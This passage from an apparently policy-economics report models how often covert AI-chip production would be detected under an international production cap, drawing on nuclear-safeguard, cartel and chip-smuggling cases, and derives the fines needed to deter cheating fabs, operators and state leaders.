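Suppose 15 per cent of cartels end each year for any reason. If the authorities discover 15 per cent a year, they eventually catch every cartel. If they discover 5 per cent, two-thirds escape, and if they discover 1 per cent, 93 per cent escape. The caught cartels would have lasted equally long on average in all three cases. Harrington and Wei found several studies and a court brief that had overlooked this, and Harrington admits making the same mistake.

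Differences between cartels distort the sample further. Cartels that are easy to find are overrepresented and do not last long, which makes the average lag look too short. Those prone to collapse often disappear before anyone finds them, which makes the average look too long. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the net error in average duration was below 20 per cent, though it reached about a third in some. They conclude that a cartel has about a 17 per cent chance per year of collapsing, being discovered or both. The average duration is thus fairly reliable, but the number of cartels never found remains unknown.

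When the rules are new, the average observed lag also understates the true average, because nobody has had time to observe a long lag. Suppose 100 schemes begin on the day a cap takes effect, and an official reviews the caught ones four years later. If λ is 1, inspectors have caught 98 of them, after an average of 0.9 years. If λ is 0.1, inspectors have caught 33, after an average of 1.9 years. The tenfold difference in the detection rate only about doubles the lag that the official sees, although the true averages are one year and ten years. These numbers are illustrative, but the record of American chip controls must show the same effect, because the controls began in October 2022 and no violation of them can yet have a known lag of much more than four years.

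How well the cartel figures apply to chip production depends on the plant. Inspectors at a fab could count physical goods and would already have a right of entry, which competition authorities seldom do, so the chance of discovery could be well above 15 per cent a year. But a state running a secret fab could keep investigators out, and it might continue production for longer than a typical cartel lasts because it would not depend on rival companies keeping a bargain.

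### How much chip smuggling nobody has seen

Chip smuggling is a case where known violations can be compared with an estimate of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100e of chips allegedly diverted towards China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power has not been publicly reported.

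Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented amount. In one, employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted servers (about 141,000 H100e). In the other, chips are apparently missing from the data centres of the Singaporean company Megaspeed (about 111,000). Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and the model behind the estimate allows for the possibility that some of the missing chips never reached China. If investigators had missed both cases, the public record would contain only about 30,000 H100e, and smuggling would look like a minor problem.

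The share of diverted computing power that remains undetected is largely an assumption. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection of tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, it made a separate estimate from the Chinese resale market by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each sells. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, against 530,000 from the diversion cases. The similar medians give the estimate some support, but the resale range, 230,000 to 2.3 million, is so wide that it would overlap with almost any plausible answer.

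These percentages are shares of a total, so converting them to yearly rates requires a few assumptions. If a quarter of the chips moved in 2024 and three-quarters in 2025, roughly as Epoch AI estimates, and each chip faced the same yearly chance of discovery until the end of April 2026, a detected share of 25 per cent implies a λ of about 0.3. A share of 10 per cent implies about 0.1, and 80 per cent about 1.8. The conversion is illustrative because it treats each chip as a separate case, whereas a single investigation can uncover thousands, and because it counts press reports as discoveries.

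When investigators catch a repeat chip smuggler, the smuggler's records often reveal earlier shipments. This is one reason Epoch AI assumes that a higher share of smuggled chips is detected than of some other illicit goods. The same should hold for a covert fab, because fabs keep detailed production data. Late discovery would often reveal all of the fab's covert output, although the operator would already have profited from the chips.

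Officials can also be slow to turn suspicion into a public accusation. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the suspected front company and the indictment that made the allegations public.

### What monitoring could add at a fab

No inspectorate monitored the chip trade in the way a production cap would require. At a declared fab, inspectors could use the cameras and component counts that the MIRI researcher described, check the perimeter, and compare outgoing goods with shipping records. Intelligence agencies could track purchases of equipment and materials, and employees could report what they see.

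Counts from different stages of the supply chain should agree, because each accelerator needs a certain amount of silicon, a fixed number of memory stacks and a place on a packaging line. An H100, for example, has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers ship enough stacks for 1.1 million accelerators and packaging plants declare one million, the difference needs an explanation. It could be spare stocks or defective parts, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove covert production.

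Such a signal takes time to stand out from ordinary error. Suppose that a monthly count is typically wrong by 200 accelerators in either direction, that the errors are independent from month to month, and that a fab makes 100 undeclared accelerators a month. The undeclared total grows in proportion to the number of months, n, while the accumulated error grows only with √n. If inspectors wait until the gap is three times the typical accumulated error, they need

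100n = 3 × 200 × √n,

which gives n = 36 months. Three independent counts of the same quality, from wafers, memory and packaging, would reduce the wait to 12 months. The figures are invented, but the saving is general: independent counts reduce the wait in proportion to their number. The saving shrinks if the counts share errors, for instance because all three rely on data from the same company.

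Inspections also set a limit on how soon a signal can arise. Let T be the interval between inspections and d the chance that one inspection notices continuing covert production. If production starts at a random moment, the next inspection comes after T/2 on average, and each failure adds another T. The expected number of failures is (1 − d)/d, so the average time to a first signal is

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2).

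| Average time to a first signal (illustration) | d = 90% | d = 50% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly inspections | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Quarterly inspections | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 28.5 months |
| Yearly inspections | 7.3 months | 18 months | 114 months |

Weak monthly inspections work about as well as strong annual ones if each visit has an independent chance of detecting something, but often the visits are not independent. If inspectors never enter the right building, as in Iraq, they have no chance of detecting anything there, however often they visit. An enforcer should therefore vary what inspectors check as well as how often they come.

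The IAEA's timeliness goals are the obvious benchmark for T. They set how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a state has diverted enough nuclear material for one bomb. The traditional goals are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The IAEA based these periods on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon component.

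For chips, the same reasoning would start from how long a cheater would need to profit from them or to train a dangerous model. A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in the fab before packaging, so inspectors could see each batch about three times if they visited monthly and about once if they visited quarterly. Finished accelerators can be used almost immediately, so they would probably need the most frequent inspections, while blank wafers could be inspected less often.

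The IAEA's timeliness goals apply to declared material, so meeting them does not guarantee quick detection of undeclared production. Iraq's declared fuel passed inspection while its undeclared programme grew. The goals also cover the time to the first sign of a problem, not the time to a formal finding. An IAEA inspector can report a discrepancy within a month, but the Board took more than two years after the first visit to Natanz to find Iran in non-compliance.

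The parties to an agreement could estimate d by secretly introducing discrepancies into the records or the stock, with the consent of the plant's owner, and counting how many the inspectors find. If inspectors found all of ten independent test discrepancies, the enforcer could say with 95 per cent confidence that d was at least 74 per cent for discrepancies of that kind. The tests would not measure how well inspectors detect a method of concealment that nobody had thought of.

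Monitoring quality also depends on preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy work could make later verification cheaper and ease the security concerns it raises. Chipmakers guard their production processes closely, and governments worry about espionage, so an agreement signed before inspectors have methods that both accept would probably start with a low λ.

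### A declared fab and a secret one

Extra output at a declared fab and output from a secret fab should have separate detection rates. Inspectors at a declared fab already know where to look and have daily access to the evidence, so the first signal could come within a few months. Most of the delay would then come from arguments over whether a discrepancy reflects cheating, poor records or ordinary waste. Requiring the company to explain a discrepancy within a fixed period could shorten that delay.

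A secret fab has no scheduled inspections, so the first signal must come from intelligence, an informant or a gap in someone else's records. But a fab takes years to build and needs specialized machines, a large and stable power supply, very pure water and hundreds of experienced engineers. Outsiders can notice all of these before the first wafer is finished. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently hide a frontier fab because of requirements like these. In the nuclear cases, construction gave foreign governments two to six years to notice a plant before it started operating.

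This advantage would shrink if a state learned to make its own lithography machines, because inspectors could no longer track the machines through a single supplier. Inspectors would also need the right to visit sites that a government has not declared. The IAEA had little practical power to do this in Iraq before 1991, and in 1997 its Board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Without a similar right, an enforcer might strongly suspect a secret fab for years without being able to prove a violation. States worried about what the chips could do would then have to decide whether to act on suspicion alone.

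### Plan A's estimate of hidden computing power

The most detailed recent attempt to estimate what a state could hide is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. Written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, *AI 2040* describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence. It describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction".

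A supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips one year before the deal, and assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The July median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for later discovery of the project, while the scenario itself assumes a covert project with about 500,000. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the corresponding expectation that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

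Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. According to Timewell (2026), the project kept revising its supplements until late September, so the July figures may not be its latest.

Most of Plan A's range lies above the 10,000 to 500,000 H100e that the MIRI researcher guessed would escape monitoring, partly because the scenario assumes a much larger world stock of chips. Both estimates are quantities of chips, not detection rates, and they mainly concern existing chips that owners hide before or around the start of an agreement, when monitoring is weakest. A production cap, by contrast, applies to chips that do not exist yet. Plan A's figures still help show what an enforcer might miss at the outset, but they depend on a demanding standard of proof. "Unambiguous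 evidence" is close to what an official finding would require, so the United States might have strong suspicions about many of the chips that the estimate counts as hidden.

Detection might also become easier with time. The project expects governments to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project remains, but this relies partly on technology that is not yet available, including reliable lie detectors. It also expects, with less confidence, that governments would probably find a covert project of that size without such tools. A penalty schedule written today should not depend on λ rising in this way.

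### A range for the detection rate

The evidence supports a λ of about 0.1 to 1 per year, with 0.3 as a middle value. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has yet tried to detect production above a chip cap.

| λ | Average lag | Still hidden after 2 years | Still hidden after 4 years | Still hidden after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 55% | 30% | 9% |
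| 1.0 | 1 year | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

A detection rate of 0.1 would suit a secret fab in a state that can keep inspectors out. It is close to the rates that the Iraqi and Syrian lags imply and slightly below the upper limits from the cartel studies. The fab's long construction period might justify a higher rate, but only if foreign intelligence agencies are looking for it.

The middle value fits a declared fab where monitoring is incomplete or where the accused government can contest each finding. Fordow's three-year lag and Epoch AI's median assumption about smuggling both imply about this rate.

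A λ of 1 requires nearly everything to work. Inspectors would need to get a first signal within about four months, which is achievable with quarterly inspections if each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the violation. Analysts and the official body would then have eight months to reach a finding. Officials can move that fast. The Board responded to Fordow's disclosure in two months, and the Commerce Department blacklisted Sophgo three months after the teardown became public. But at Natanz and Al Kibar they took years. Until blind tests and a few real disputes have shown that both the inspectors and the official body are quick, the penalty for extra output at a declared fab should be based on a λ closer to 0.3 than 1.

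Even the lowest rate in the table implies that inspectors will find every violation if the agreement lasts long enough. Neither the nuclear record nor the cartel data can confirm this, because both leave out the cases that nobody found. If an enforcer believes that some plants are undetectable, it should treat their share as a separate probability instead of lowering λ. With λ at 0.3 and one plant in five undetectable, for example, 44 per cent of covert plants would still be hidden after four years and 27 per cent after eight, and the share would never fall below 20 per cent.

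## Calculating the penalty when discovery comes late

Becker's condition compares a gain with a penalty as if both arrived on the same day. Garoupa and Jellal (2004) point out in *Dynamic Law Enforcement with Learning* that most economic theory of law enforcement is static in the same way. They list offences that continue until they are detected among the situations that need a model that includes time, and running a covert chip is one such offence.

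The model below adds time to the condition for a single chip. It combines standard elements into a model specific to covert chip production, and all its numbers are illustrative.

### One chip, run by its maker

An operator secretly makes one accelerator at a cost of c and rents out its computing power. The chip's annual earnings, after running costs, start at r dollars and fall at the depreciation rate δ, so after t years they are r × e^(−δt). Inspectors seize the chip on the day they discover it, so with detection rate λ the chance that the operator still has it after t years is e^(−λt). The operator also discounts the future at a rate ρ, so a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−ρt) today.

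Multiplying these together gives the expected value today of what the chip earns at time t:

r × e^(−δt) × e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) = r × e^(−(ρ+δ+λ)t).

Adding this up over all future dates gives

expected earnings = r / (ρ + δ + λ).

The risk of seizure affects the operator exactly as faster depreciation would, because both reduce the later earnings most.

The operator pays a fine F, but only τ years after discovery. The chance that discovery falls in a short interval dt around time t is λ × e^(−λt) × dt, and a fine that follows from it is worth F × e^(−ρ(t+τ)) today. Adding up over all possible discovery dates gives

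expected fine = F × λ/(λ+ρ) × e^(−ρτ).

The fraction λ/(λ+ρ) accounts for the wait until discovery, and e^(−ρτ) for the wait between discovery and payment. Cheating does not pay if the expected fine is at least the expected earnings minus the production cost, so the smallest fine that deters is

F = [r/(ρ+δ+λ) − c] × (λ+ρ)/λ × e^(ρτ).

Suppose r is $20,000, c is $5,000, λ is 0.25 (an average detection lag of four years) and τ is two years. The discount rate is 0.10, a placeholder until the discussion of how to choose one.

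A chip that loses value quickly, with δ at 0.35, would earn $44,400 in present value over its life if nobody ever found it. The operator expects to collect $20,000/0.70, or about $28,600, before seizure, which is 64 per cent of the lifetime value and leaves a gain of $23,600 after the production cost. Each dollar of the fine counts for only 58 cents today, so the fine has to be about $40,300.

With δ at 0.05, the lifetime value is $133,300. The operator expects to collect $50,000 of it, or 37.5 per cent, which leaves a gain of $45,000 after the production cost. The fine has to be about $76,900 to deter production.

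In both cases the fine is 1.71 times the expected gain. Inspectors always find the chip eventually in this model, so the extra 71 per cent is due entirely to delay. The wait for discovery multiplies the fine by 1.4, and the two-year wait for payment multiplies it by a further 1.22.

### How much the detection rate matters

The next table repeats the calculation for the range of detection rates that the evidence from nuclear safeguards, cartels and smuggling supports.

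| Detection rate λ | Average lag | Fine needed if δ = 0.35 | Fine needed if δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | $76,600 | $183,200 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | $40,300 | $76,900 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | $35,300 | $64,200 |
| 1.0 | 1 year | $11,800 | $16,600 |

Moving from the highest detection rate to the lowest multiplies the fine by 6 to 11, while moving from fast to slow depreciation multiplies it by 1.4 to 2.4. An enforcer with a limited research budget should therefore estimate λ before refining δ.

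Seizure alone could deter the operator only if the chip's expected earnings before seizure were less than the $5,000 it cost to make. That would require inspectors to find covert chips within about three months on average, which is shorter than any detection lag in the nuclear or chip cases.

These fines are also somewhat too low, because a constant λ overstates the chance of early discovery. If the first signal, firm suspicion and official finding each take a third of the four-year lag on average, the fine rises from $40,300 to $50,800 for the fast-depreciating chip and from $76,900 to $91,000 for the slow-depreciating one.

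Chips that inspectors can never find have a larger effect on the required fine. Suppose one covert chip in five is undetectable and the operator does not know in advance whether its own chip is one of them. The fine needed to deter the operator is then $57,200 with fast depreciation and $131,800 with slow depreciation. No fine deters an operator who knows that its chip is undetectable.

The model suits a cheater who wants money. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same constant detection rate in a model of two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In that model, a finding helps only if it comes within the response window, the time the other country has to act before the cheater's advantage becomes decisive. With λ at 0.25, inspectors would have only a 22 per cent chance of making a finding within a 12-month window. Gan leaves discounting out of the main calculation,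 but notes that including it would reduce the cheater's loss from a late finding, so deterrence would require more monitoring.

### Larger fines or faster discovery

In *Time and Punishment*, Davis (1988) modelled criminals who choose how often to offend, knowing that offending more often leads to earlier detection. Davis concluded that raising the probability of detection is more likely to deter them than a comparable increase in penalties, whatever their attitude to risk.

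The one-chip model gives the opposite ranking. At a fine of $40,300, the operator with the fast-depreciating chip just breaks even. Raising the fine by 20 per cent gives the operator an expected loss of $4,700, while raising λ by 20 per cent instead gives it an expected loss of $3,100. This operator has only one chip, so it cannot respond by changing its pace. Inspectors would also find the chip eventually, and a higher λ only means they find it sooner. The ranking evidently depends on the details of the model, so neither result is a safe general rule for a chip cap.

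The case for faster discovery is stronger when the penalty is spread over many years, as a ban on buying chipmaking equipment would be. Polinsky and Shavell (1999) use prison terms to show why in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*. A longer sentence adds years at the end, which the offender discounts most. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, doubling a five-year term makes it only 62 per cent worse for the offender in present terms, whereas doubling the probability of the five-year term would double the expected punishment. The same arithmetic applies to trade sanctions if a government experiences each year of them as equally bad. It does not apply to a single fine, because doubling the fine doubles its present value.

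### Does fast depreciation weaken deterrence?

Whether fast depreciation favours the cheater depends on what the two chips being compared have in common. It seems to favour the cheater, who has little left to lose when inspectors arrive if the chip earns most of its money early. But in the example above, the fast-depreciating chip needed the smaller fine.

| Illustration | δ = 0.35 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
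| *Same starting earnings* | | |
| Starting earnings per year | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Lifetime value | $44,400 | $133,300 |
| Expected earnings before seizure | $28,600 | $50,000 |
| Fine needed | $40,300 | $76,900 |
| *Same lifetime value* | | |
| Starting earnings per year | $20,000 | $6,700 |
| Lifetime value | $44,400 | $44,400 |
| Expected earnings before seizure | $28,600 | $16,700 |
| Fine needed | $40,300 | $19,900 |

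The claim is correct if both chips have the same lifetime value, but wrong if they earn the same amount at the start. In the first case, the operator of the fast-depreciating chip gets 64 per cent of that value before seizure, compared with 37.5 per cent for the slow one, and the fine has to be twice as large. In the second case, the operator still collects a larger share of the fast-depreciating chip's value, but that value is only a third of the slow one's.

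An enforcer comparing two products that sell legally for the same price should hold lifetime value fixed, because the price roughly reflects what buyers expect each chip to earn over its life. Someone drafting a production cap should instead hold starting earnings fixed, because an H100 earns the market rate on the day the cap takes effect, however quickly its earnings decline afterward. With starting earnings fixed, slower depreciation calls for a larger fine. A fine based on today's depreciation rates would probably be too small, because a cap on computing power would probably slow depreciation and might also raise starting earnings by making chips scarce.

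Under both assumptions, depreciation weakens the part of the penalty that comes from seizing the chip. If the enforcer fined the operator but let it keep the chip, the fine would have to rise from $40,300 to $67,400 for the fast-depreciating chip and from $76,900 to $219,400 for the slow one, with the same starting earnings. Seizure is therefore equivalent to a $27,100 fine in the first case and a $142,500 fine in the second. Slow depreciation becomes a much more serious problem if the agreement gives inspectors no right to seize chips.

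### A fab that sells the chip

If a fab sells covert chips outright, depreciation affects it only through the price buyers will pay, which depends on whether they fear seizure. Suppose a buyer would use the chip as the operator does, has the same discount rate, and expects inspectors to find the chip at the same rate. This buyer would pay at most the lifetime value, r/(ρ+δ), for a legal chip and r/(ρ+δ+λ) for a covert one. Fear of seizure cuts this maximum price by 36 per cent when δ is 0.35, from $44,400 to $28,600, and by 62.5 per cent when δ is 0.05, from $133,300 to $50,000.

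A fab that sells to such buyers has the same expected gain as the operator, so the same fine deters it. But some buyers might not know the chips are illegal, or might live where inspectors can't reach them. They would pay up to the full lifetime value, and the fine on the fab would have to be as high as $67,400 or $219,400, the same as for an operator who keeps its chip. Publicly seizing even a few chips could therefore reduce what every later buyer is willing to pay.

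Fining buyers would have a similar effect. With the same timing and detection rate, a $10,000 fine on the buyer lowers the price the buyer will pay by about $5,850, which reduces the fine needed on the fab by $10,000. This could help if the fab's government protects it but its customers have assets elsewhere, provided buyers know about the fine before they buy.

An enforcer that knows the actual sale price does not need to estimate δ. Suppose a covert chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $30,000. The fab gains $25,000, so the fine has to be 1.71 times that, or about $42,700, however quickly the chip loses value afterwards.

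Faster discovery lowers the fine less when the fab sells its chips, because inspectors can't interrupt earnings the fab has already collected. If the sale price stays at $30,000, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the fine from $61,100 to $33,600. For the operator of a fast-depreciating chip, the same increase lowers it from $76,600 to $11,800.

### Production that continues until discovery

A covert production line would normally make many chips. If it makes n chips a year until inspectors find it, its expected total output is

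n / λ.

At 10,000 chips a year and a detection rate (λ) of 0.25 per year, the line makes an average of 40,000 chips before detection. With λ at 0.1, it makes an average of 100,000. The actual number could be much higher or lower because detection times vary widely. With λ at 0.25, half of such lines would last less than 2.8 years, and one in seven would last more than eight.

Suppose the fab gains $25,000 on every chip, as in the sale above, and that this stays constant. A single fine for the whole scheme would then have to be

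(n × $25,000 / λ) × e^(ρτ),

which is $1.22 billion. The fine equals the undiscounted gain on the expected output, increased only for the two years between discovery and payment. The wait for discovery drops out of the formula because it reduces the present value of the fine and of the continuing profits in the same proportion.

The enforcer could instead charge $42,700 for every chip. Both schedules make the average scheme unprofitable at the outset, but they treat short and long schemes very differently.

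| Discovery after (illustration) | Chips made | Fab's gain | Single fine | Fine per chip, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 | $0.25 billion | $1.22 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 4 years | 40,000 | $1.00 billion | $1.22 billion | $1.71 billion |
| 10 years | 100,000 | $2.50 billion | $1.22 billion | $4.27 billion |

Once a fab has started covert production, a single fine gives it little reason to stop if inspectors could still discover its past output, because it would owe the same $1.22 billion whether it made another 10,000 chips or none. A fine per chip makes each further chip unprofitable, however many the fab has already made.

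Research on cartels supports the fine per chip. Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, found that a higher multiple of damages lowers the price a cartel eventually settles on, while the size of a fixed fine has no effect on it. Motchenkova and Kort (2006), in *Analysis of Current Penalty Schemes for Violations of Antitrust Laws*, compared a fixed fine with one proportional to a firm's accumulated illegal gains. In their model, a fixed fine large enough to stop price-fixing completely would also bankrupt the firm, while a moderate proportional fine stops it in the long run.

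The proportional fine works so well there partly because a firm can be convicted only while it is still fixing prices, so it can escape a large accumulated liability by stopping. A covert fab might not escape this way, since inspectors could find its chips running in a data centre years after the production line closed. An agreement could restore the incentive to stop by offering reduced fines to fabs that shut down and report themselves.

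Fast depreciation also limits how long production stays profitable. Suppose an operator's fab keeps making the same design and the operator runs the chips itself. With δ at 0.35, the expected earnings of a new chip fall from $28,600 at the start to the $5,000 production cost after about five years. The operator would then stop even without a fine, and its expected output would be about 28,500 chips instead of 40,000. With δ at 0.05, the design would stay profitable for 46 years. Slow depreciation therefore increases both the gain from each covert chip and the number of chips worth making.

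### Why cartel multiples are too low for chips

Harrington (2014), in *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion*, found that much smaller fines can be enough to deter collusion. In this model, the fine grows with each year of collusion, but a fraction β of the accumulated amount disappears each year as evidence is lost. If authorities convict a cartel with probability α each year, a fine of at most β/α times each year's illegal profit is enough to deter it. A fine that does not grow over time needs a multiple of 1/α. For values Harrington considers plausible, the multiple is between 0.125 and 2.5 for the growing fine, compared with 5 to 20 for the fixed one.

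In the one-chip model, the fine always exceeds the expected gain. Harrington's multiple can be below 1 because his fine only has to make the cartel unstable, not unprofitable. Each member can leave, undercut the others and, by assumption, face no further risk of conviction for the past. Once the accumulated fine is large enough, leaving is more attractive than staying, and members who foresee this never form the cartel.

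A single company or state running a covert fab has no partners who could undercut it, so the fine has to remove the profit. The argument might apply in part to a scheme that needs a fab, a packaging company and a memory supplier from different countries. Any of them could report the others, but because they don't compete for the same customers, they would gain from reporting only if offered a reward or an amnesty. Harrington also cautions that the result requires sophisticated, far-sighted managers.

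### When larger schemes are easier to find

So far λ has been the same for small and large schemes, but a larger scheme uses more materials, employs more people and leaves larger gaps in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a facility running 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, although inspectors could not rule one out with full confidence. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to an owner and expect much of the remainder to be traceable too. That leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which sets an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

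Suppose the detection rate for a covert production line is 0.05 plus 0.02 for every thousand chips it makes a year. The fab still gains $25,000 per chip.

| Chips per year (illustration) | λ | Average lag | Expected total output | Fine needed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 11 years | 22,200 | $64,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 4 years | 40,000 | $42,700 |
| 50,000 | 1.05 | 11 months | 47,600 | $33,400 |

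Producing 25 times as fast only about doubles the expected output, because inspectors find the line so much sooner. A fab that needs chips quickly might still choose the faster rate, since it gets them within a year instead of over a decade. A state racing to train a dangerous model could reasonably accept almost certain discovery in exchange for an early start.

A fab that wants profit has the opposite incentive. If the enforcer fines it $42,700 per chip, a line making 10,000 a year just breaks even. The fab could instead make about 3,000 a year, which lowers λ to 0.11 and gives an expected profit of about $95 million in present value. Akyapi and Turner (2022), in *Cartel Penalties Under Endogenous Detection*, found similar behaviour in a model where higher prices make a cartel easier to detect. When detection is sensitive enough to price, the cartel charges less to stay hidden.

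The enforcer could base the fine per chip on the smallest scheme it wants to deter, but big schemes would then face very large fines. It could instead add a fixed charge to the fine per chip. In this example, a charge of about $230 million would make every size of scheme unprofitable. The European Commission's 2006 fining guidelines have this structure. As Harrington describes them, a cartel member owes up to 30 per cent of a year's sales for each year of participation, plus 15 to 25 per cent of a year's sales regardless of duration.

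Governments could also link the fine directly to the chance of discovery. *Determination of optimal penalties for antitrust violations (2008)* finds that complete deterrence is possible if the penalty rises with the seriousness of the offence and is higher where enforcement is less likely. For chips, this would mean a higher fine per chip for output from a secret fab than for extra output at a declared one. The same logic would lead to a lower fine per chip for large schemes, but few governments would accept a rule that appears to reward large-scale cheating.

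An operator of covert chips could also spread them over many small sites to avoid detection. This helps only if finding one site doesn't lead inspectors to the others. If each of ten small sites has a detection rate of 0.05 and discovering one exposes the rest, the combined rate is 0.5, twice the rate assumed for a single chip in the main example.

### When evidence is lost

A penalty can also shrink over time if the enforcer finds the scheme but can prove only part of it. In *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, Harrington (2004) describes the accumulated penalty as a "hidden liability" that a firm incurs only on discovery and that shrinks each year as damages become harder to document. In the 2014 model, if the liability shrinks by 5 per cent a year, a cartel that lasted eight years pays for the equivalent of only 6.7 years, or 5.3 if the rate is 12.5 per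 cent.

For a covert chip, let the provable part of the fine fall at a rate β after production. The expected fine becomes

F × λ/(λ+ρ+β) × e^(−ρτ),

so the loss of evidence has the same effect as a higher discount rate on the wait for discovery. In the sale that gains the fab $25,000, the fine has to rise from $42,700 to $48,900 if β is 0.05, and to $58,000 if β is 0.125. A legal limit on how far back a penalty may reach would have a similar effect but would cut off the older part of the liability all at once.

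The damage is greater if lost evidence makes discovery less likely. Suppose a fab makes one batch of chips, sells it and closes the line, and the detection rate starts at 0.25 but halves every 2.8 years. Inspectors then never find 37 per cent of such schemes, and the fine for a chip with a $25,000 gain has to be about $62,600. An operator that keeps its chips running benefits less from the passage of time, since the chips and their power consumption remain as evidence.

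Record-keeping rules could keep β low. If every fab had to deposit its production data with a third party each month, investigators could reconstruct old output without relying on the fab's own archive. Secret fabs would not comply, but unless their whole supply chain was covert, they would still need memory and packaging from suppliers that did.

Penalties also lose value if they do not carry interest. American cartel penalties do not, and Harrington cites an estimate that this halved their real value in the mid-1970s, when the average cartel lasted 8.6 years. In the one-chip model, charging interest at the operator's own discount rate from production to payment would cancel the effect of delay. The fine for the fast-depreciating chip could then start at $23,600, the expected gain, instead of $40,300. If inspectors found the chip after four years and the operator paid two years later, the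 operator would owe about $43,000.

The detection rate may also fall because inspectors lose practice. Garoupa and Jellal model an enforcement agency that learns from each conviction and gradually forgets, so detecting offences becomes more expensive when there are few of them. A chip cap that deterred nearly everyone would give its inspectors almost no real cases. The planted discrepancies used to test inspectors would then also train them, and if inspectors began to find a smaller share of these, that would be a reason to raise the fine.

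## Choosing the discount rate

All the fines calculated so far use a discount rate ρ of 0.10. The right value depends on who decides to cheat, since a company, its chief executive and a government can each have a different reason to care less about a delayed penalty.

### Companies, executives and governments

Listokin (2007) points out in *Crime and (with a lag) punishment* that, for someone who can borrow at 10 per cent, a fine of $11 in a year is no heavier than a fine of $10 today. A company's discount rate should therefore reflect its cost of capital, the average return that its lenders and shareholders require. NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026) puts this at 10.55 per cent a year for American semiconductor companies and 6.96 per cent for the whole market. The semiconductor figure corresponds to a ρ of 0.10.

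Most companies demand more than this from their investments. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collected the discount rates that large companies mention in calls with financial analysts. On average, these were 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. In the United States, the gap between these rates and companies' perceived cost of capital grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. The gap is wider at companies that face little competition, as the leading chipmakers do. Adding 3 to 5 points to the semiconductor figure gives a ρ of about 0.13 to 0.14.

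A finance department might instead treat a possible fine as a debt and discount it at the company's borrowing rate. NYU Stern lists an average pre-tax borrowing rate of 5.29 per cent for semiconductor companies, which gives a ρ of about 0.05. A range of 0.05 to 0.15 is therefore reasonable for a company. An enforcer would not need to revise this range often, because most companies change their discount rates less than once in five years.

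The chief executive may care about the fine only if it arrives before they leave. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) gives an average tenure of 8.5 years at the 1,500 American companies it covers, and nearly 40 per cent of the chief executives who left in 2025 did so within their first five years. Suppose a chief executive has a constant annual chance of leaving of 1/8.5, or about 0.12, and ignores anything that happens afterwards. With λ at 0.25 and two years between the finding and the payment, they have only a 54 per cent chance of still being in charge when the company pays. They therefore discount the fine at ρ plus 0.12, which is 0.22 if ρ is 0.10.

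Even executives who stay may not suffer much. *Does Price Fixing Benefit Corporate Managers?* found that managers of cartel firms had greater job security and higher cash bonuses, and that authorities seldom penalized them personally. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) argues that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties on the company or the managers. It also warns that reducing penalties for self-reporting can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable, which is a reason to be cautious about offering such reductions to covert fabs.

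The temptation may be greatest shortly before an executive retires. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) presents a model in which managers manipulate their results more in their final years in office. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that going to prison at all may hurt white-collar offenders more than the length of the term. If the law allows prison terms for executives, a likely short sentence may therefore be better policy than an unlikely long one.

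Governments can usually borrow at lower rates than chipmakers, which suggests a low ρ, but their leaders may have a deadline. Suppose a leader faces an election in four years, ignores everything after it, and starts covert production today. With the same λ and a two-year enforcement delay, the penalty arrives before the election only if inspectors make their finding within two years, which has a 39 per cent chance. If production starts two years before the election, the penalty cannot arrive in time, so no fine can deter the leader. Leaders who do not face elections may look further ahead, unless they have a strategic deadline.

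### How the required fine changes with ρ

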